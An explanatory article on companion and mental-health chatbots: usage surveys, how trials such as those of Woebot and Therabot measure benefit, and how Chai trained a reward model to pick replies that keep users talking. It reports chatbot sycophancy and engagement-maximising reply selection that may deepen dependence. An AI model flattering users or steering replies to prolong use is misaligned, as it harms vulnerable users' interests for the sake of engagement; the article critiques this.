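# Companion and mental-health chatbots: how their effects are measured and how engagement goals affect their safeguards

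## Two kinds of chatbot and two ways of counting success

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Early mental-health chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, relied mainly on decision trees to choose among replies their makers had written beforehand. Most chatbots now use a large language model, which is trained on a large body of text and can compose a new reply to almost anything a user types. Millions of people talk to such programs about loneliness, anxiety, grief or their marriages. Some of the companies that make them test whether users' symptoms improve. Others measure success by how long people talk, how often they return and whether they pay, and may hesitate to add a feature that protects users by sending them away.

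Clinical support chatbots are designed to reduce the symptoms of a mental-health condition or to support treatment, and their makers present them that way. Companion chatbots play the role of a friend, partner or character in an ongoing personal conversation with the user. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, handle many kinds of tasks, and people also use them for emotional support.

The same underlying language model can serve for all of these, but developers adapt it differently. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the clinical approach. Most of the team comes from Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. By the paper's definition, the developer of a mental-health chatbot trains the model further for mental health, adds suitable guardrails, and rewards it for health outcomes and clinically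 suitable replies "in addition to or instead of" engagement, meaning how much people use the product. Companion chatbots, by contrast, have no particular task. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes them as systems that reply with empathy and exist to sustain a long bond.

In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of both ChatGPT and the companion app Replika moved freely between company and practical help. The law, however, looks mainly at intended use, which is what the maker says its product is for. A maker that offers a chatbot for everyday stress may not have to follow the medical-device rules that would apply if it sold the same software as a treatment for depression. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces those rules in the US, had authorised no chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, according to *Science & Tech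 Spotlight*, a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

### How many people use them for support

Most people who seek emotional support from a chatbot use a general-purpose one. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Of these adults, 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. 44% had used ChatGPT, and 3% had used Character.AI, a companion platform. Young people use chatbots for emotional support more often. A Pew chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, shows that the share among adults under 30 is twice the national one. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use chatbots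 for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% of adults in Britain had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Among these users, 68% had used general-purpose AI and 5% a product designed for companionship, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). This implies that fewer than 2% of all adults had used a companion product.

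Enock and Margetts (2026) found a far larger number in *Large Language Models in the UK*. Of the 2,002 UK adults they surveyed, 20.2% had used an AI companion at some time, though 31% of these users had tried one only once or twice. The 20.2% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because 93% of this online panel had used a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC.

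Clinical support chatbots are the hardest to count. The charity Mental Health UK commissioned a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in late 2025. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of those, 66% used general-purpose products and 29% used products specific to mental health. About one person in nine therefore used a specialised product, but this estimate is based on a single commercial poll.

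These percentages are imprecise because they depend heavily on question wording and sampling. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a share of nearly 3% among adolescents in England, a small fraction of RAND's American figure. At the high end, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental-health concerns in a typical week. They included ordinary personal difficulties in that category, recruited from a commercial panel, and warn against treating the result as nationally representative. The surveys agree that general-purpose products are the most widely used. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) found that even among 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social reasons, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 19.7% named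 a dedicated companion app.

Counting conversations instead of people gives a much smaller number. OpenAI analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in 2025, when the product had 700 million weekly users (*How people are using ChatGPT*). Only 1.9% concerned relationships, feelings and personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because someone who has fifty conversations about work and one about a divorce is counted among the people who discuss personal matters with a chatbot, even though only about 2% of their conversations are personal.

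The market for companion apps is small compared with ChatGPT but has grown quickly. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. De Freitas puts the number of active users at 28 million for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika.

### How researchers test a treatment

To test whether a chatbot relieves depression, researchers first decide who is eligible, for instance adults with at least moderate symptoms and no immediate risk of suicide. The result then applies only to similar people, so it doesn't cover users at immediate risk of suicide.

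Next they randomly assign each participant to the chatbot or to a control condition, which is whatever the comparison group gets. This makes the study a randomised controlled trial. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a chatbot differ from people who do not. It also matters because depression often lifts by itself and people tend to enrol at a low point, so many feel better two months later whatever they do. In a single-arm trial, where everyone gets the product, researchers cannot separate that recovery from the product's effect. The choice of control condition also affects how hard it is to show a benefit. A chatbot can outperform a waiting list more easily than it can outperform reading material or another app, which give the comparison group something to do and some hope of improvement.

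Researchers commonly measure depression symptoms with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that Kurt Kroenke, Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams published in 2001. Its nine items cover low mood, loss of interest, sleep, tiredness, appetite, a sense of failure, concentration, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. The person marks how often each has been a problem over the past two weeks: not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The points add up to a total between 0 and 27. Clinicians usually read 5 to 9 as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe.

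The effect size lets readers compare such scores across studies. Suppose both groups start at an average of 15, and eight weeks later the chatbot group averages 9 and the waiting list 12. The chatbot group improved by six points, but only three of those are attributed to the chatbot, because the waiting list improved by three without it. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, is 5 in each group, the effect size is (12 − 9) / 5 = 0.6. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

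Researchers then measure again at a later follow-up to learn whether the gain lasts after the programme ends. Some participants will have dropped out by then. If those who felt worse left, the average for those who stayed makes the product look better than it is, so careful analysts include everyone they assigned, even those who quit. People who keep answering questions are rarely typical. When Stamatis and colleagues wrote to 7,415 former users of Ash, 393 replied. Those who replied had used the app for a median of 10 sessions, compared with 2 for those who didn't.

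Finally, researchers record adverse events, meaning any harm or worsening during the trial, whether or not the chatbot caused it, and compare the two groups. A poll has no comparison group. In the Mental Health UK survey, 66% of those who had used chatbots for support found them beneficial and 11% said the chatbot made them feel more anxious or depressed, but the survey can't show how many would have improved or worsened without one.

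### What a consumer product counts

A company that sells a chatbot to the public can get most of the measurements it wants from its own servers. Session length is how many minutes or messages one conversation lasts. Daily and weekly return measure how many users come back within a day or a week. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who still use the chatbot thirty days after they started. Paid conversion is the share of free users who begin to pay, and renewal means a customer pays for another period. Renewal is often automatic, so it includes people who forgot to cancel.

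Usage figures cost almost nothing to collect, cover every user and are available the same day. Measuring change with the PHQ-9 requires users to fill in a form twice, weeks apart. De Freitas also notes that companion apps typically make their money from engagement.

The company can also run experiments. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares what they do. This works like a randomised trial, often with far more people than a clinical study could enrol. The company could use a symptom score as the outcome, but return rate and session length are easier to measure.

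User ratings record what people think of a chatbot, but they don't measure outcomes, meaning changes in the user's condition. RAND's young respondents mostly rated the advice as helpful, but the researchers warned in HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) that this might reflect a chatbot's tendency to flatter. This tendency, called sycophancy, involves agreeing with users and praising them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

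### Engagement as dose and as target

Clinical researchers also count usage, because in a trial it shows how much of the treatment each participant received. A participant who opens the chatbot twice in eight weeks has hardly had the treatment, and if most participants do that, the trial will fail even if the conversations would have helped. A clinical developer may therefore work as hard as a companion company to bring people back.

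More use of a chatbot does not prove more benefit, because participants who use it heavily and recover may have been more motivated from the start. To avoid this problem, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned one kind of dose, the chatbot's warmth. They adjusted the internal workings of an open language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, while a separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation.

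In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The trial is good evidence that people's wish to return to a chatbot can grow while they enjoy it less and are no better off. It is not evidence against therapy chatbots, because the participants were members of the public rather than patients and the model was not a clinical product.

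Engagement becomes a target when a company chooses whichever version of its product increases it. Usage may go up because the chatbot helps or is fun, but also because the user has become dependent, or is getting worse and needs to talk more. Ueda and colleagues found that the odds of heavy use were 2.4 times as high among respondents with suicidal thoughts as among others. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't determine whether distress led to heavy use or heavy use deepened the distress. Minutes per user would increase in either case.

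Two hypothetical subscribers, Ana and Ben, each talk to the same chatbot for forty minutes every evening for a month, and both renew. Ana's PHQ-9 depression score falls from 16 to 8. She has used the evenings to plan her days and has started seeing friends again. Ben's score rises from 11 to 19. He no longer answers the phone, and he talks to no one but the chatbot. Their usage records are identical, and their average score is 13.5 both before and after, so neither measure shows that Ben got worse. This is why a good trial also reports how many participants deteriorated. If Ana now feels well enough to cancel, the company will lose a subscriber because the treatment worked.

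### Safeguards that end a conversation

A safeguard is a feature or rule meant to protect the user. Crisis referral gives someone who mentions suicide the contact details of a helpline or an emergency service. Referral onward points a user with lasting symptoms to a doctor or therapist. Break reminders interrupt a long conversation. Age limits keep children out of a product, or out of parts of it. User monitoring means watching conversations for signs that a person is at risk or getting worse, which companies mostly do with software. In human review, a member of staff reads what the software has flagged and decides what to do.

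Several of these safeguards succeed only when they reduce use. A crisis referral works if the user stops typing and calls someone, a break reminder works if the user closes the app, and an age limit works if a child never opens it. Monitoring and human review don't necessarily reduce use, but they cost money, and a flagged conversation may well end in a referral. If a company A/B tested break reminders and judged them by session length, it would reject the version that worked. The conflict between safeguards and engagement may ease over a longer period, because trust can keep users with a product and lawsuits are expensive.

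Whether sending people away benefits them, though, depends on where they go. Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the British market in January 2026, and Stamatis and colleagues asked former users what they had relied on most since then. The most common answer was general-purpose AI, at 27.1%, while 26% had sought no support, 8.1% named a private therapist and 4.9% named the National Health Service. These percentages are rough, because Slingshot's own staff ran the survey and only one user in nineteen replied. Still, a safeguard that closes a conversation can leave some people with nobody to talk to.

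## Woebot and Therabot: chatbots tested as treatments

Woebot and Therabot are clinical support chatbots that researchers have tested in randomised trials. About 1.5 million people used Woebot, which was scripted, before its maker closed the app in 2025. Therabot generates its replies with a large language model. Researchers at Dartmouth College built it and tested it on adults with clinical-level symptoms, but the public cannot download it.

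### Woebot's scripts and the 2017 student trial

Woebot taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice distorted thoughts, such as "I'm a total failure", and rewrite them more accurately. Conversations lasted 90 seconds to ten minutes. The chatbot asked what was going on and how the user felt, and a decision tree selected the next message. Users who reported anxiety got help with whatever was causing it, while others got a short video or a word game about distorted thinking. Woebot also sent a message every day or two to start a new conversation, followed up on the user's goals, and drew a weekly chart of their moods.

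*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the first randomised trial of a text-only therapy chatbot, Woebot. The trial recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media site. A computer assigned 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and 36 to receive a link to a free National Institute of Mental Health e-book about depression in college students. Nearly half of the participants had moderately severe or severe depression at the start.

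The Woebot group checked in 12 times on average. Two to three weeks after the start, the average PHQ-9 score, adjusted for starting scores, was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the e-book group. The effect size was 0.44, slightly below medium. Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

This is a modest result from a small trial, and uneven dropout weakens it. In the e-book group, 31% gave no second set of answers, compared with 9% in the Woebot group. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis by estimating the missing scores from the available data, but that works only if the people who left resembled those who stayed. The improvement also varied oddly between symptoms. Within the Woebot group, the PHQ-9 item on slowness or restlessness improved greatly (an effect size of 2.09), while the item on feeling down barely changed (0.14).

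The e-book was a tougher comparison than a waiting list, but it contained no CBT exercises and gave people little reason to come back, so the trial can't separate the effect of conversation from the effects of CBT or of any daily contact. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing Woebot with an interactive CBT programme in future. Darcy, one of the three authors, founded the company that made Woebot, although Stanford collected the symptom data.

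Later trials did not settle the matter. In one, young people who used Woebot for four weeks did about as well as those in a CBT group led by a clinician. However, *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of such studies, notes that the trial reported neither an effect size nor a significance test. *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* compared a version of Woebot for teenagers with a waiting list, while both groups kept their usual care.

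In October 2023 the company tested whether generative AI would improve the product. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports that 81 people received a version of Woebot with generative features and 79 received an otherwise identical scripted version, without being told which they had. The trial lasted two weeks, with no follow-up and no group without a chatbot, so it was not suited to showing whether either version relieved depression. Linda Michaels, a psychologist and co-founder of the Psychotherapy Action Network, made a similar objection when the trial began, telling the Institute for Public Accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health?* that user satisfaction was "a fairly meaningless metric" for treatment effectiveness.

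### What employers and health plans paid for

The company, Woebot Health, came to rely on organisations to distribute its product. When it announced a partnership to reach employees of small and medium-sized businesses, it said it would help more people this way than through app stores alone. It sold health plans a monthly subscription, and its sales booklet, *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot* (2024), emphasised usage. At one partner, 43% of patients had started using Woebot, compared with an average of about 18% for digital mental-health tools. Of all users, 48% had three or more sessions. The booklet also cited symptom results, but these came from an eight-week trial with no comparison group.

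Another selling point was that Woebot formed a "human-level bond" with users within three to five days. The evidence came from the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire therapists use to measure how far a client trusts them and agrees with them about goals. For *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, researchers invited people to complete it three to five days after they registered. According to the booklet, the study included 36,070 users, about a fifth of the 177,212 who registered during the study periods. People who disliked Woebot had probably stopped using it by the time the invitation came and were unlikely to answer.

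Digital health companies have traditionally charged a fee for every person a plan covers, regardless of how many use the product or recover. In *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025), the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit organisation that evaluates such products, estimated the usual price of a self-guided programme at $2 per member per month. At that price, a plan with 10,000 members would pay $240,000 a year. PHTI's model assumes that 4.2% of members in a commercial plan take part, so the plan would pay about $570 a year for each of its 420 users.

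This kind of fee doesn't directly reward use or outcomes, but customers have an obvious reason to leave if use is low. In a survey by the benefits consultancy WTW, 56% of employers called low engagement a key challenge, according to Behavioral Health Business' *Employers Becoming 'Allergic' to Per Member Per Month Contracting* (2023).

The best evidence on renewals comes from PHTI's *2025 State of Digital Health Purchasing* (2025), a survey of 309 people who buy digital health products for employers, health plans and hospital systems. Most of their contracts ran for two years or less. Respondents chose the three factors that would most likely make them change products. Among employers, 74% chose cost, 53% chose user satisfaction, 21% chose lack of meaningful engagement and only 18% chose poor clinical outcomes. A larger share of health plans chose poor outcomes (43%), though more of them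 chose cost (59%), and 26% chose lack of meaningful engagement.

Some contracts tie payment to performance, but buyers often count usage as performance. Among the 148 buyers with such contracts, 86% counted registration or enrolment and 59% counted continued use, while 62% used patient-reported measures, such as symptom questionnaires. In its guide to these contracts, PHTI (2026) reports that buyers often get a discount on future fees instead of a refund for poor performance.

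So employers mostly judged products on price and on whether staff liked them, while health plans gave clinical results more weight. But PHTI asked about all kinds of digital health products, and its figures don't show why any particular customer kept or dropped Woebot.

### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health told users in April 2025 that it would retire the app on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Users could download their conversations until then. In 2021 the FDA had given the company's product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review but does not authorise its sale.

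*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. The requirements were a problem even for the scripted product, and adding a language model made them harder to meet because the FDA had issued no guidance on how developers should test one. A team of nine stayed on to build something that would avoid FDA regulation. This explanation for the shutdown is the founder's own, and a company with higher revenue might have been able to afford the process. Still, a company that had run randomised trials left the market while general-purpose chatbots, which needed no such evidence, kept gaining users.

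### The Therabot trial

Dartmouth began developing Therabot in 2019. Its team, which included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, wrote dialogues between imaginary therapists and patients and used them to train a language model. The work took more than 100,000 hours, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The model generated each reply from the participant's new message, the earlier conversation and a fixed prompt.

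*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers sorted them into three groups: people with major depressive disorder, people with generalised anxiety disorder (which involves persistent worry), and people at high risk of an eating disorder. Within each group, they randomly assigned participants to Therabot (106 in total) or a waiting list (104). Participants qualified by reporting clinically significant symptoms themselves, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), although Dartmouth's press release described them as diagnosed.

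For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group to talk every day. They could still use it without prompts for another four weeks. Both groups answered symptom questionnaires at the start, at four weeks and at eight weeks. The waiting-list group then received Therabot too, which ended the comparison.

Of the participants assigned to Therabot, 95% tried it. On average, they sent 260 messages on 24 different days and used it for a little more than six hours in total, which Dartmouth equates with about eight therapy sessions. Their average score on the Working Alliance Inventory was 3.59, similar to what patients in ordinary outpatient therapy report. Heinz and colleagues report that, when asked how much Therabot resembled a real therapist, participants gave it an average of 4.90 out of 7.

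Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* that he had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Participants often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. A companion company would also value this engagement, but Heinz and colleagues measured symptoms too and had a comparison group.

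### How much of the 51% fall was due to Therabot

Dartmouth announced that symptoms had fallen by 51% on average in participants with depression and by 31% in those with anxiety. In those at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. News reports widely repeated the 51% figure, which is a within-group change. It compares Therabot users' scores after eight weeks with their scores at the start, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

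The waiting list gives an estimate of how much people would have improved without Therabot. Psychiatric News reports that after four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is the trial's estimate of Therabot's effect. The remaining 2.63 points, or 43% of the Therabot group's improvement, also occurred in people who were only waiting.

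By eight weeks, average scores had fallen by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 points in the waiting-list group, a difference of 3.7 points. The Therabot group's fall amounts to 51% if its average starting score was about 15.5. If the waiting-list group started at the same level, its scores fell by about 27%. A fair headline would have included both percentages.

Scores also fell more with Therabot in the other two groups, each measured on its own questionnaire. Anxiety scores fell by 3.2 points with Therabot and 1.1 without it, and scores for eating-disorder concerns fell by 10.2 points compared with 3.7. The published effect sizes were medium to large by the usual convention, at 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety, and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders.

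These results are less exceptional beside those of older products. PHTI pooled trials of self-guided digital programmes among people who weren't in therapy and found that PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.9 points, 3.9 more than in the control groups. Those programmes mostly offer lessons and exercises, some with a human coach. The trials enrolled different people and used various comparisons, so a gap of 0.2 or 0.4 points means little. But these figures give no evidence that a generative chatbot relieves depression better than a good set of digital lessons.

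### The staff who read the messages

A person monitored every interaction with Therabot and intervened if a reply was harmful or not evidence-based, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice.

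How often staff stepped in depends on whether one counts per message or per user. Around 100 people used Therabot and sent roughly 26,000 messages in total, so staff corrected about one reply for every 2,000 messages. Safety interventions look much more frequent, at about one for every seven users. At that rate, a public version with 100,000 users would need about 15,000 interventions over a similar period. The real number could be higher or lower, because the estimate is based on only 15 interventions and the same participant may have needed help more than once.

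Therabot also automatically displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected talk of suicide. Without staff, participants would have depended on that button and on choosing to press it, and the 13 inappropriate replies would have gone uncorrected. A call or message from a concerned researcher may also have helped some participants feel better. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of Therabot and its staff, and the results may not apply to the software alone.

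Michael Heinz, the study's first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team has to be able to intervene, possibly at once. Before the trial, more than 90% of an earlier version's replies had met the team's standard for good therapeutic practice. This gave the researchers enough confidence to start, although up to one reply in ten had fallen short.

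Commercial products have operated with much less supervision. Woebot's software scanned for worrying language and, when it detected any, offered the user a list of emergency contacts. Woebot Health told health plans that its staff did not review such language in real time and that Woebot was not a crisis service. This limited supervision was less dangerous than it would be with a language model because Woebot's messages were scripted, so it could not invent advice, though it could still misinterpret what a user wrote.

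### Objections to the trial

The chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, which promotes psychotherapy, criticised the Therabot study in a letter published by MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. The chair objected that Therabot's developer had run the trial, that the treatment lasted only four weeks, and that the comparison group received no treatment. These complaints are reasonable, though therapists have a professional interest in the matter.

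The trial's most serious weakness is its use of a waiting list for comparison. Hope about a new treatment can itself lift people's mood, while some people on a waiting list may put off looking for other help because they expect treatment later. Talking about one's problems every day to anything attentive might also help a little. All of these effects would widen the gap between the groups, and the whole gap is counted as Therabot's effect. PHTI also warned that waiting lists may bias results in digital mental-health research generally.

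Self-report makes the problem worse, because participants scored their own symptoms knowing whether they had access to Therabot. Someone who has spent six hours with a friendly chatbot may be inclined to report that it worked. Interviewers who did not know each participant's group would reduce this risk, but such interviews cost far more than a questionnaire.

Developers often run the first trial of their own treatment, because nobody else has the software or the motivation. Random assignment prevents them from giving the chatbot to the people most likely to recover, but they can still choose a comparison that is easy to beat. Only a trial by an independent team could show whether others get the same result.

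Heinz and colleagues accept much of this. They call for future research with an active control condition and for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. Jacobson has made stronger claims in public. He compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", and he later called the evidence for Therabot's effectiveness strong, according to Geisel School of Medicine's *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?*. The trial gives good evidence that people improve more with a supervised Therabot than on a waiting list. The comparison with therapists is much weaker, because no participant was assigned to one and the therapy results come from other studies, with different patients and control conditions.

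### Trials with other comparisons

The later pilot study *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a chatbot trained in solution-focused brief therapy with an untrained chatbot based on ChatGPT-4o and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. Solution-focused brief therapy concentrates on goals and practical steps more than on the history of a problem. The comparison with ChatGPT matters most in practice because most people who seek support from AI already use a general-purpose product. If the specialised chatbot does no better, its extra training has added little. However, the pilot enrolled people who weren't patients or looking for treatment, so many had little room to improve.

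Another trial separated the quality of the therapy from people's feelings about AI. According to Cordos, a peer reviewer writing in *Review Reports*, the researchers divided young adults with anxiety into three groups for four weeks. One group received CBT from an AI, another received online CBT from a human but was told it came from an AI, and the third received nothing. Both treated groups believed they were talking to a machine, so a difference between them would reflect what the therapist or the AI wrote. Cordos values the study for its evidence on the current limitations of AI-delivered therapy.

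The multi-institution trial *AI for proactive mental health*, published in NEJM AI, tested prevention among college students. Over six weeks, students assigned a wellness-oriented AI companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who weren't, De Freitas reports. They also became less lonely and felt more connected to their university. These results are encouraging for a product that aims to keep healthy people well, but the trial has the same weakness as the Therabot trial, because the comparison group got no alternative activity. It also does not show that the app can treat depression.

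Pooling many trials gives a smaller estimate of the benefit than the Therabot trial did. *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog article, summarises a meta-analysis by Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues, published in npj Digital Medicine in March 2026. Across 38 randomised trials with 7,401 participants, chatbots reduced depression with an effect size of 0.31 and anxiety with an effect size of 0.28. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect of 0.31 is about 1.5 points.

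Even this may be too high. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials in their analysis to have a high risk of bias, mainly because participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot. They also found signs of publication bias, where trials with disappointing results stay unpublished. In the chatbots' favour, effects were strongest in people who already had symptoms. But it is doubtful that the effects last. According to the same article, a 2024 analysis by Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at three months.

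### The 16% figure and the 2026 review of harms

Articles about therapy chatbots often state that only 16% of those based on large language models have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. SmarterArticles traces the figure to a 2025 review in World Psychiatry by Yining Hua, Steve Siddals, John Torous and colleagues. The team sorted 160 studies of mental-health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 into three stages of testing. Bench testing checks whether the software works technically, pilot testing checks whether people will use it, and efficacy testing checks whether their symptoms improve.

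Of the studies of chatbots based on large language models, 16% tested efficacy and 77% were at an early stage of validation. Among all 160 studies, which included many scripted chatbots such as Woebot, 47% tested efficacy. The 16% is a share of published studies, not of the chatbots people use. Most commercial products never appear in an academic study, so the share of products with evidence from an efficacy trial is probably much lower.

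The figure is also getting old, because the review stopped at 2024, before Heinz and colleagues published the Therabot trial and before the trials of 2025 and 2026. Language-model chatbots were new at the time, and some of the gap between 16% and 47% may reflect how long trials take. Therabot took about six years to go from the start of development to a published result.

There is even less evidence about harm. In August 2026, Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues published a review in npj Digital Medicine of how language-model chatbots might damage mental health. They searched five databases, found 3,137 candidate papers and kept 119. From these they listed 22 types of harm in five categories, according to SmarterArticles. They described the conceptual work on harms as speculative. They also concluded that it remains unclear how often sycophancy, bias and hallucination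 (presenting something false as fact) occur and how they affect users.

Current trials are too small to measure those rates. If a harm never occurred among Therabot's 106 participants, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, 30,000 of a product's million users would be harmed.

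## Chai: a companion trained to keep people talking

Chai is a companion app on which people create characters, such as friends, mentors or fictional figures, and talk to the ones that others have made. Its maker, Chai Research, has published the clearest account of how a company trains a companion for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company picked replies that would keep people talking and tested the method on its own users. The paper describes an app with millions of daily users, but the founder, William Beauchamp, later recalled about 100,000 around that time, in an early 2025 interview with Latent Space, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI*.

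### Conversation length and retention

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who enjoy a conversation will continue it and come back for more. They measure the first of these with mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of messages a user sends per conversation:

MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|

Here D is a set of conversations, |D| is how many there are, and |C| is the number of user messages in conversation C. Three conversations with 4, 10 and 40 user messages have an MCL of 54 / 3 = 18.

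For the second, they use day-X retention, where X is usually 30. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, a later Chai paper, write it as a formula:

R(k) = S(k) / |G|

On its blog, Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric". Retention is the share of a group of new users who use the chatbot on a given day after joining. If 10,000 people join and 1,200 of them talk to it on day 30, day-30 retention is 12%. Because retention takes a month to measure, the company uses conversation length as a quick approximation.

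Irvine and colleagues left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the average because a few very long ones can skew it heavily. On 25 October 2022, the platform hosted 531,044 conversations. Half ended within ten messages, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. The cutoff makes statistical sense, but it also removes the most extreme use from the company's main quick test.

### How the app chose a reply

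The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open language model, further trained on novels and other literature. A much smaller model, called the reward model, scored its replies. Training the reward model required millions of replies marked as engaging or not. Paying people to mark them would have been slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues derived the marks from users' behaviour.

The continuation label records whether the user kept talking after a reply. When a conversation ends, the last K replies get a 0 and all earlier ones get a 1. With K = 2, a reply counts as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages after it. The retry label gives a 0 to any reply the user replaced by pressing a button for a new one, and a 1 to all others. For the star label, the app asked users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply got a 1 if it reached a chosen number,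 such as four. This label is less automatic than the others because users have to stop and give a rating.

Users' behaviour provides far more data than their ratings. Chai Research's blog reports 70 million replies a day, which produced 14 million retries, 6 million conversation endings and only 700,000 star ratings. The blog lists a conversation ending as one sign of a bad reply.

From these labels, the reward model learned to estimate the probability that a reply would be engaging, given the conversation so far. The app then used best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot drafted N replies to each user message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. N was 4 in most of the tests. By early 2025 it was 16, according to Beauchamp, who told Latent Space that a simple reward model can start from the question "do you think the user is going to respond to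 it?"

### What the tests found

Irvine and colleagues drew their training data from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. They then A/B tested the chatbot with and without a reward model.

A reward model trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%, and each tenfold increase in training data added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain. Drafting more candidate replies also made conversations longer. The largest increase the paper reports is 70%.

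The company measured retention by following groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to users who had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, so an increase of 30% could mean that 13 users in 100 remained instead of 10. The paper's abstract attributes the 30% gain in retention to the 70% gain in conversation length, but no model in the retention test lengthened conversations by more than 23.6%. The model that lengthened them most also had the lowest retention, so conversation length was an unreliable guide even to Chai's commercial goal of retaining users.

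A reward model that targeted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Users already gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the star label carried little information.

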